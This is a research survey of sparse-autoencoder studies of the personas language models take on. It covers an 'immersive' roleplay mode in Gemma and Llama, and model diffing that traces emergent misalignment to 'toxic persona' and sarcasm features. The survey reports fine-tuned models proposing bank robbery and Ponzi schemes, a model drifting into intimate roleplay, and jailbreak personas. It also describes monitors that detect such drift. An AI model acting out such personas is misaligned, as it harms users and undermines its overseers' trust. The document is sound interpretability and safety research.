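| 2575 (layer 9) | Describes itself as an AI | 94.9% | 47.0–98.9% | 21.1% |
| 143 (layer 17) | Comforts the user | 99.7% | 99.5–100% | 0.0% |
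| 2439 (layer 17) | Offers reassurance that it is there to help | 85.4% | 8.4–69.3% | 0.1% |
| 794 (layer 22) | Describes itself as Gemma | 86.2% | 11.0–67.7% | 0.0% |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is the model's default way of speaking and that a persona modifies it instead of replacing it. In their view, a persona, unlike a story character, keeps a core associated with the Assistant.

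They also compared the settings as sets of features. They counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting.

| Features present in both | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The entropy filter probably exaggerates the separation between the Assistant and Story. It removed features that were about equally common in all six groups, including the Assistant and Story, but it would have kept a feature that the Assistant shared with all the personas and not with Story. The table therefore describes the overlap among features that distinguish the groups, not among all the features the model uses.

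The low densities in Story could also have another explanation. Feature 143 could be inactive because the user has not expressed an emotion, rather than because a story character is a different kind of speaker. No character has spoken yet at the boundary tokens, either. The steering results give some independent support for the researchers' conclusion, since most of the features that gave personas the Assistant's traits or identity did not affect story characters. A closer comparison would give a story character the same emotional messages and ask the model to write the character's reply.

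The evidence is better for the relationship between the Assistant and the personas, whose prompts differ less. The number of selected features common to the Assistant and all four personas fell from 24 at layer 9 to 20 and then 9 in deeper layers, so the speakers became more distinct with depth. The personas diverged from the Assistant in different ways. To measure similarity in style and subject, the researchers divided the observed overlap in Tone and Concept features by the overlap expected by chance. At layer 22, this ratio was 2.03 between the Assistant and Jane and 0.37 between the Assistant and the robot. The robot sounded least like the Assistant, but it shared more of the features connected with being a machine that performs tasks, and its Assistant-inducing features were the strongest of the four personas.

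Murugan found less overlap between personas in *Persona Subgraphs*. The eight personas studied in Gemma-2-2B shared only 21.3% of their features on average. The features specific to each persona were concentrated in layers 21 to 24, which fits the finding that speakers become more distinct with depth. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Murugan selected features differently and studied a different model, but they show that the apparent size of a common core depends on how researchers count shared features.

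### Immersive Simulation Mode

The Narrative features were unexpectedly connected to the Assistant-inducing features. Subtracting a Narrative feature's direction would normally make the writing plainer, but for 11 of these features it also made personas and stories sound more like the Assistant. Features 4360 and 133 at layer 9 separated the Assistant from the other settings especially clearly. The table counts a feature as active in a sample if it is active on any token.

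| Group | Density of 4360 | Density of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Jamy (janitor) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Jane (teacher) | 98.3% | 45.0% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Poppy (dog) | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Story, on request | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Story, continued from an opening | 20.5% | 100.0% |

Danilov and colleagues consider these features part of an Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of as an Assistant portraying one. Feature 4360 acts like a switch at the start of a reply. It is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mainly the newline before the reply, and is usually inactive when the model continues an existing story. Feature 133 is active on 21% to 43% of tokens, over longer stretches of a character's speech.

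Steering shows the difference between the two ways of writing. When the model plays Lyra, an archivist, it normally begins with her adjusting her spectacles in a velvet robe that smells of old parchment. When the researchers subtracted feature 133, she said, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." When they added the feature to the Assistant's answer about its name, the model drifted into prose about sunlight and ripples. The researchers do not claim that the two features are necessary for the mode or make up all of it. They think the mode may be part of what moves a model away from its default character on the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues.

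Neither feature would have passed the 40% threshold on the Assistant samples alone. The search found them because they were common in the personas and stories, and the researchers could then look for them in the Assistant's replies. Feature 133 was most often active when the user was stressed (23% of samples) or angry (16.2%). Disgust, helplessness, fear and anxiety also raised its density, especially when the emotion concerned the Assistant or the user.

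Strong emotion therefore made the mode more likely, but even stress left feature 133 inactive in most samples. When the feature was active in the Assistant setting, its peak averaged 68, compared with 202 to 341 for the four personas. One published example clearly resembles roleplay. When a user called the model a "wise digital oracle", it pretended to adjust a pair of digital spectacles, and subtracting feature 133 restored an ordinary offer of help. Another example could simply be a sympathetic reply, since the model advised a user who was too stressed to choose a yoga mat to breathe, both with and without steering.

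The user's wording, as well as the emotion, may affect whether feature 133 activates. Playful messages activated it in about 6% of samples, whether they concerned the model, the user or somebody else, and in the oracle message the user invited the model to play a part. One could separate the two influences by comparing equally emotional messages with and without wording that treats the model as if it had a body or a fictional identity.

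### Repeating the search on Llama

Danilov and colleagues repeated the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SAEs that other researchers had trained. These SAEs had about 131,000 features, twice as many as the ones for Gemma. They used the same thresholds and user prompts, and the filters left 274, 314 and 417 features at layers 7, 15 and 23.

The replication showed the same main pattern. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity had an average density of 74% for the Assistant and 56% for the personas, but at most 0.1% for Story. The Assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with Roleplay at the three layers, but only 0, 2 and 4 with Story. The result is therefore probably not specific to Gemma or its dictionaries. The replication used the same prompts and filters, so it does not rule out problems with them.

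Llama also had a feature resembling the immersive mode, but it was a single feature instead of a pair. Feature 101460 at layer 15 had a density of 0% for the Assistant, at least 99.8% for each persona, and 100% for requested stories. It was active in 85.8% of continued stories, whereas Gemma's switch was mostly inactive in them.

Llama's Assistant did not enter the mode in its first reply, even on emotional prompts that had made Gemma theatrical. The researchers therefore tested longer conversations, with Qwen-3.7 Max playing the user for 10 turns. They used 12 emotional prompts that had activated the mode in Gemma and 12 neutral ones. On the emotional prompts, Gemma's feature 133 was active from the start and averaged 72% of its level for the personas. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its persona level by the fourth turn. Both features stayed close to zero in the neutral conversations.

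In one conversation, the user at first felt incompetent about a tiling project. Llama started with ordinary advice, but by the tenth turn it was describing how it held the user close and guided their hand to a putty knife. But an active feature did not always lead to such behaviour. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals.

The experiment shows that Llama can drift into the mode, but it is weaker evidence that emotion alone causes this. The researchers told Qwen to maintain its emotional mood, keep treating the model as having a body if it had begun that way, and if anything "deepen the immersion", so Llama may have been responding to a user who increasingly treated the conversation as a scene. The comparison with Gemma is also uneven, because the researchers chose the emotional prompts for their effect on Gemma.

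### What the search found and what the researchers supplied

The samples were labelled as the Assistant, a persona or Story. No label covered the immersive mode, a state that personas and stories share and the Assistant occasionally enters, so a probe trained on these labels would have counted Gemma's theatrical replies as ordinary examples of the Assistant. The search also found features that make the Assistant interrupt a story to comment on it, although nobody had supplied examples of this behaviour.

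*The Assistant in Disguise* reports that the researchers expected to find a widespread feature for the Assistant's manner of speaking. They found none that changed only the style, and concluded that the Assistant's manner appears when the immersive mode is absent. This is possible, but the filters might also have removed such a feature, because story requests can also begin with the Assistant's usual preamble.

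The researchers supplied the contrasts that revealed the mode. They chose the four personas and the three settings, two of which had the model write as or about a character. They also chose the tokens, thresholds and steering strengths, told the judge to look for one effect per feature, and assigned the final names. A search with historical figures, professional advisers or several people in one conversation might have found other shared states in the same dictionary.

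The measurements don't fully support the name "Immersive Simulation Mode", because feature 133 might respond to vivid writing in general rather than to speaking as a character. The researchers could test this by asking the Assistant for a vivid description of an empty landscape, with no speaker or story. If feature 133 were active throughout the description, a name about literary style would fit better. If it stayed inactive but became active when a character spoke in plain prose, that would support the current name.

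## Finding unexpected personas by comparing a model before and after training

Danilov and colleagues looked for features that differ between situations within one model. In model diffing, researchers instead look for features that differ between two versions of a model, usually from before and after further training. This is useful when training has unintentionally changed a model's character, because researchers don't need to know in advance what the new character is.

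The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. After fine-tuning on incorrect car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as ways to make money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not make the models malicious.

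A researcher choosing labels from this training data might have trained a probe for incorrect car advice, but the change in the model's behaviour was closer to "being evil". Wang and colleagues compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning to find concepts that might connect the training data to this change.

### Ranking features by how much they change

To measure the behaviour, the researchers used 44 open-ended prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

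They ran the prompts through both versions of the model and applied the same SAE, with 2.1 million features, to the middle layer of each. For every feature j, they averaged the activation over all prompts and tokens except the system message, and calculated the change:

Δ_j = mean(z_j after fine-tuning) − mean(z_j before fine-tuning)

This method takes a difference of means between two versions of a model instead of two kinds of text. The researchers averaged the changes over nine misaligned models, one fine-tuned on insecure code and eight on obviously incorrect advice. They then numbered the features by the size of their increase, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest.

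Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They tested the 40 most effective ones at 15 strengths, and for each feature chose the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment, and confirmed that subtracting these features made the misaligned models behave better. They interpreted the features only after these steps, by examining the texts that activated each one most strongly.

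The steering test is necessary because fine-tuning also changes features that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose that training on bad medical advice raises the average activation of a "medical vocabulary" feature from 1 to 4 and that of a "villain" feature from 0.5 to 2. The vocabulary feature ranks higher because it increased by 3 and the villain feature by only 1.5. If training on good medical advice also raises the vocabulary feature to 4 but leaves the villain feature at 0.5, the two fine-tuned models differ by 0 on the vocabulary feature and 1.5 on the villain feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made this second comparison. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models by chance, so *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses the variation between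 runs as a threshold that a before-and-after difference has to exceed.

### The toxic persona feature

Feature #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) cites a wartime transcript in which a German pilot fondly recalls firing on a crowd in a market square. In chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks and offensive passages. Its peak activation distinguished jailbreaks that assign the model a transgressive character from harmless prompts (AUROC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUROC 0.93). The researchers concluded that the feature represents a character with consistent traits and called it the "toxic persona".

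Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil villain. When asked to design a religion, for example, it proposed one based on power over other people. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI, this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. Steering strong enough to cause misalignment also caused some answers to be incoherent or end abruptly.

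The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers had looked for features that increased in misaligned models on the same prompts. But they had not used the models trained on correct answers in the ranking, so the feature could have increased in those too.

Feature #10 could also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, low activation doesn't rule out misaligned answers, because some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned and often incoherent answers with little activity in the feature.

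Wang and colleagues investigated why training on bad advice strengthens a toxic persona feature. They steered the original model with this feature and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every incorrect advice dataset and got worse on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce the model's prediction errors by strengthening the feature, which would also bring out the persona's behaviour on other subjects.

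Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or a similar tone, including "sarcastic advice", "understatement" and "scathing review". Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with the "sarcasm/satire" feature caused factual errors. Obviously incorrect advice tended to activate sarcasm features, and subtly incorrect advice tended to activate "understatement". A probe trained to detect evil might have merged these personas or missed the sarcastic ones.

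### How the search depended on a known behaviour

Although the search did not need a list of personas, the researchers still had to choose a behaviour to measure. The prompts affected which features ranked highly, and the grader determined which ones passed the steering test. If the researchers had measured flattery instead, they would probably have kept different features.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this dependence by repeating the ranking with 100 examples from each of the nine training datasets instead of the 44 prompts.

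| Feature | Rank on evaluation prompts | Rank on training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Not in top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |

Someone reading through the top 100 features would therefore have seen the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features. But without a steering test for misalignment, they would have had to pick out these features as important from many unrelated ones. The researchers also describe their case as relatively easy, because the bad behaviour was already known and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

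A fixed dictionary limits the search to features it already contains. Two alternatives also train the dictionary on the changed model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning an SAE in stages, first on the original model with the new data, then on the changed model with the original data, and finally on the changed model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the model's fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, but gives each feature a separate decoder vector for each model. A feature whose vector is long in one model and short in the other appears to belong mainly to the first. However, Shi and colleagues warn that such differences can come partly from how the crosscoder was trained.

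### The assistant persona feature

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the ranking, the features that became less active. These have negative numbers, with #-1 marking the largest decrease. The researchers added each of the bottom 1,000 features back to the misaligned models and checked whether the models' answers improved.

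Feature #-1 worked best. Restoring it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other features that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent.

On web documents, the feature is most active on instructional and explanatory text, which an automated description called "explanatory content". In chats, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant message, and no other feature in the dictionary is as active there. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and "you" in the user's message. The researchers named it the "assistant persona" feature, which they would have had little reason to do from the web documents alone.

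Steering results also support the name. Adding the feature made answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it made them abstract and whimsical. The whimsical answers resemble the theatrical writing that Lu and colleagues produced by steering other models away from the Assistant.

Misaligned persona features could push models toward or away from misalignment, whereas many of the features that became less active after training could restore good behaviour but had little ability to make the original model malicious. OpenAI describes the first group as drivers of misalignment and the second as protective. The asymmetry may arise because a model that moves away from the Assistant could become many other characters, most of them harmless.

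### What selection by activation difference can miss

The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, selected features by estimating their effect on particular answers. Their method needs only one model, if the model sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

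The method starts with the loss L, which is lower when the model considers an answer more probable. For feature i at token t of the prompt, it estimates how much L would rise if the activation along the feature's decoder direction returned to its average:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at token t, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the decoder direction, and g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to a. Suppose one feature is 4 units above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.5. Its attribution is −(−0.5)(4) = 2. A second feature is 10 units above average but has no effect on the loss, so its attribution is 0. If both were at their averages before fine-tuning, ranking by activation difference would put the second feature first.

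To focus on misalignment, the researchers subtracted each feature's attribution for an aligned answer from its attribution for a misaligned answer to the same prompt. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ. The method can therefore miss a feature that first becomes active during the answer. It also relies on an approximation that is poor when a feature's effect changes sharply with its strength.

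They used 35 pairs of answers to apply the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer models toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference did, and their average effect was larger. The method still requires knowing which behaviour to look for, because someone has to label the answers as aligned or misaligned.

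In a second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases, although the behaviours seem different. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments. Steering with it made answers aggressive and extreme, and raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. This suggests that a general style of expression, as well as a villainous character, can produce misaligned answers.

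### Repeating the search in four open models

Vetter and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4o findings apply to open models. They fine-tuned four models on good or bad advice about medicine, law and security, and examined the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each field. Most had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the researchers read their descriptions and picked 25 to 39 per model to steer with, favouring those related to jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or safety.

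| Model | Features steered | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The 62.1% comes from adding one feature, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", to an aligned version of Gemma 3. Like GPT-4o's toxic persona, this feature responds to jailbreaks and makes the model speak as a villain. The strongest features in the other models were more varied. One in Gemma 2, for example, made the model produce strict moral rules about gender.

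Features chosen at random from the same top 200 almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions helped the researchers choose. But a feature's rank by activation change did not predict its steering effect, which supports the criticism by Dupre la Tour and Mossing. The researchers may also have missed features that cause misalignment because their descriptions didn't sound relevant.

The open models also lost features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Restoring a feature for claims about the assistant's role reduced misalignment in Llama's medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%. Feature #-1 had a similar effect in GPT-4o.

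To investigate where the harmful features come from, the researchers measured how strongly these features activated on one million web documents. The highest-ranking documents often described villains, domination or manipulation, and many came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. The models' pretraining data is not public, so these documents show what kind of text activates the features but not which texts the models learned them from.

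Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Even when the researchers turned them into answers to questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents gave a rate of 4.0% under the same conditions. The villainous content therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the question-and-answer format, the model-written wording, or both.

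### A persona subspace extracted in advance

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) started from a label instead. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, process each response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The response tokens were identical, so their wording could not explain the difference in activations.

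The differences varied between prompts, so Nadaf summarised them with four directions for each of four fields: medicine, finance, sports and code. The overlap between the subspaces spanned by each field's directions averaged 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces. The model therefore represented recklessness similarly across fields before it had learned any bad advice.

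Nadaf removed all four directions of this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent.

However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The operation may have kept the narrow training from generalizing, or kept the model from representing a reckless character at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third, so the fine-tuned model probably had other ways to produce it. All the results come from a single model.

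This experiment and the SAE studies both support the general idea that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model can already represent. The SAE studies start with a fine-tuned model and work back to its features. Nadaf's method can extract the persona before fine-tuning, but only because the researcher chose to contrast reckless speakers with cautious ones.

A single misaligned persona may not explain every case. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Olmo. The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04, and removing the code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that the directions depend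 on the field.

Two fine-tuned models can share a feature even when their overall directions differ. Suppose fine-tuning on medical advice changes three features by (1, 5, 0) and fine-tuning on code changes them by (1, 0, 5). The first feature rises equally in both models, but the two changes have a cosine similarity of 1/26, or about 0.04. If the first feature were the toxic persona, a ranking averaged over both models would still find it. This could reconcile the low similarity with the GPT-4o result, but it would not explain why removing one direction made another model worse.

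Li and colleagues also question the persona explanation. After harmful fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to prompts whose activations resembled those of the training data. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore strengthen a persona in some contexts without giving the model a new character everywhere.

### Whether a probe could have found the toxic persona

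Once someone had named the toxic persona, a probe could probably have detected it, using jailbreaks that assign a transgressive character as positive examples and other jailbreaks as negative ones. But researchers would first have had to know that this character mattered for a model trained on bad car advice. Nadaf chose the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers after the OpenAI researchers had connected emergent misalignment to personas.

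Measuring a model on a general list of traits can sometimes detect the change without identifying the persona. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning. They then measured how far each model moved along these directions during training, and trained a classifier to predict misalignment from the seven measurements.

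On three datasets that the classifier had not trained on, it missed 4 of 217 misaligned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and falsely flagged 5 of 251 others. Its AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.939 for a single "evil" direction and 0.873 for an SAE. The SAE had only 256 features, so its lower score is not strong evidence against dictionaries like OpenAI's. The classifier needed earlier training runs with known rates of misalignment, and it detects misalignment without identifying its cause.

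A direction with a plausible name can also be a poor detector. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a "reckless advisor" direction that increased reckless advice when the researchers added it to a model and reduced it when they subtracted it from a misaligned one. However, the direction was only slightly better than chance at identifying the harmful examples in the training data (AUROC 0.615). It responded to confident, specific instructions, whether or not they were harmful.

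## Judging what a learned dictionary has missed

A dictionary search can find roles that researchers did not list in advance, as when Danilov and colleagues found an immersive mode and OpenAI's researchers found a toxic persona. But it can find a role only if the dictionary has a feature that responds to it. The training objective does not guarantee that even a large dictionary has such a feature for every role the model represents, because a role can affect the model's behaviour without contributing much to sparse reconstruction.

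### Why a rare role may have no feature

Suppose an SAE has room for one more feature and two roles compete for it. Each role is present on a share p of tokens, where it adds a component of squared length a² to the activation. The two components are perpendicular to each other and to everything the dictionary already covers. Without a feature for the role, the reconstruction error on those tokens includes a². With one, this error disappears, but the SAE pays the penalty λ for an extra active feature. The average gain from learning the role is

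gain = p(a² − λ)

With λ = 0.1, a rare but strong role and a common but weak one compare as follows:

- rare role (p = 0.001, a² = 4): 0.001 × 3.9 = 0.0039
- common role (p = 0.1, a² = 0.5): 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

The gain from learning the common role is about ten times as large, so the SAE learns that one, even though the rare role changes the activation far more when it occurs. The rare role would have to be present on slightly more than 1% of tokens for the SAE to learn it instead. Roles don't compete this way when a researcher trains a probe, because the researcher can collect as many examples of the rare role as the probe needs.

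In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover known features. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. The most common features appeared in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four SAE designs with the right number of features and the right number active at a time. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

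An SAE can also miss features for reasons other than rarity. When the researchers made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a similar design that sets the limit across a whole batch of inputs recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The choice of SAE can therefore matter as much as the frequency of a role. The percentages may not apply to language models, because the test used random directions and features that occurred independently, whereas a persona tends to occur together with its own vocabulary and subjects.

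### When a specific role absorbs a general one

A larger dictionary often splits a concept into narrower ones, such as "math" into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that respond to tokens beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. They detect splits by training a probe on the best single feature and then on the best two. If the second feature improves the probe considerably, the concept is probably split across the two. A split role takes more work to find, but each part may still be recognisable. For example, a "user" feature might become one for users who ask questions and another for users who complain.

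Absorption is harder to notice. It can happen when one concept implies another, as "pirate" implies "fictional character". Suppose the direction for "fictional character" is (1, 0) and the direction for "pirate" is (0, 1), so that the activation is (1, 1) when the model speaks as a pirate. A dictionary with one feature for each direction would need both features to reconstruct this activation, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the pirate feature's direction were (1, 1) instead, that feature could reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. The "fictional character" feature then responds to ghosts and wizards but stays inactive for pirates.

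Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four exactly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

They then found a case in Gemma-2-2B where feature 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but is inactive on the token "short". Another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", supplies the missing information. Its direction overlaps only slightly with that of a linear probe for S (cosine similarity 0.12), but it is so active on this token that it contributes about as much along the probe's direction as feature 6510 normally does. Ablating it made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Ablation no longer had a significant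 effect if they removed the part of the feature that overlapped with the probe beforehand.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. No SAE matched the linear probes at identifying first letters.

A low density is therefore weak evidence that a role is absent. Danilov and colleagues found that a feature for reassuring the user was active much less often for one persona than for the Assistant. The persona may be less reassuring, or a feature specific to that persona may have absorbed the concept. A difference of means for reassurance could help distinguish these explanations, because it does not depend on which feature carries the information.

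### Roles that last for a whole turn

Some roles are present for hundreds of tokens at a time. "The assistant is speaking", for example, is true throughout a reply. Although the objective rewards sparsity, being common increases a role's gain, p(a² − λ), as long as a² is larger than λ. But if a persistent role is faint, with a² = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the gain is negative however common the role is. The same role might still be easy to detect over a 400-token reply, because averaging the activations, as Lu and colleagues do, cancels much of the variation between tokens. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token separately, so it cannot benefit from averaging.

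Dictionaries do contain features that are active much of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, which some researchers had suspected were by-products of training. They removed the directions of these dense features from the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model's activations.

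Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long passages, as a feature for a speaker's turn would. They come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the active member of a pair often changes when the topic does. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with such a feature moved the model's continuations towards the topic that the feature had followed in that text. In 2% to 5% of cases, a language-model judge given examples from the same text couldn't decide which feature a continuation matched. With examples from other texts, it couldn't decide in 53% to 80% of cases.

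The study did not test roles, but a role feature could work similarly. One feature in a pair might track whoever is speaking and the other the person being addressed, with different people in each conversation. Features are usually named by comparing their strongest examples across many texts. These examples would have no speaker in common, so the resulting description might be vague. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones.

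Some training methods, including the one for Gemma Scope 2, deliberately discourage dense features, meaning those that activate frequently. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe a penalty that makes frequent features rarer and easier to interpret. A reader objected that a frequent feature may be part of something the model represents densely, in which case splitting it up would make the dictionary less faithful to the model. The researchers agreed this was plausible.

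### How much the dictionary changes between training runs

An SAE starts from random weights, and two runs on the same activations can learn different features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if the other dictionary contains a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They cite an earlier study that found only about 30% of features were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B. A role that seems to be missing from one dictionary may therefore have a feature in another, so repeating the search with a second dictionary is a simple check. Another study they cite found that the subspaces spanned by the features are more stable than the features themselves, so a role may also recur as a different combination of features.

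Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten models, the most important features tended to be less stable across runs than other features. They ranked features by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction error. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause was massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at certain tokens. In the middle layers, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Many combinations of features can reconstruct this direction equally well, and each run finds a different one. When the researchers removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction, the share of top-50 features that recurred across runs in the affected models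 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For existing dictionaries, it worked almost as well to leave features that overlap with this component out of the ranking.

Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the first component holds 99% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 20% of the rest. The SAE still explains 99.8% of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the variance missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. The missed variance could include information about roles.

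Crosscoders, shared dictionaries that researchers can use for model diffing, have the same problem. In Delisle and Tan's tests on pairs of activation sets from one model, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred in another run. Removing the first component raised that share to 83% to 93%.

These results could affect searches for roles, because researchers often take activations at the markers between turns. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in SAEs for three of the models overlapped with the first component. If turn markers had massive activations, a dictionary would have almost no capacity left there to represent the next speaker's role.

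It is not yet clear whether turn markers have massive activations. Delisle and Tan used encyclopedia articles, which contain no turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations were mainly at the first token, and excluding it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Gemma-2-2B, running the model without its start-of-text marker reduced the share from 77% to 9%. Turn markers are also special tokens, but they have a different function. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% without the first token, so massive activations can occur elsewhere. Comparing the length of the activations at turn markers and at ordinary words in real chats would answer the question for any given model.

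Danilov and colleagues' search is partly protected against false findings of this kind, because they did not rank features by ablation and their entropy filter would remove a feature that was active at every boundary regardless of who was speaking. These choices would not protect against missing features. Delisle and Tan also examined Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for a smaller model in the same family, and found that the dictionaries typically left about twice as large a share of the variance unexplained outside the first component as overall.

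### Why good scores do not guarantee good features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept the decoder directions close to random ones. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the ordinary SAEs should do much better on them than these versions.

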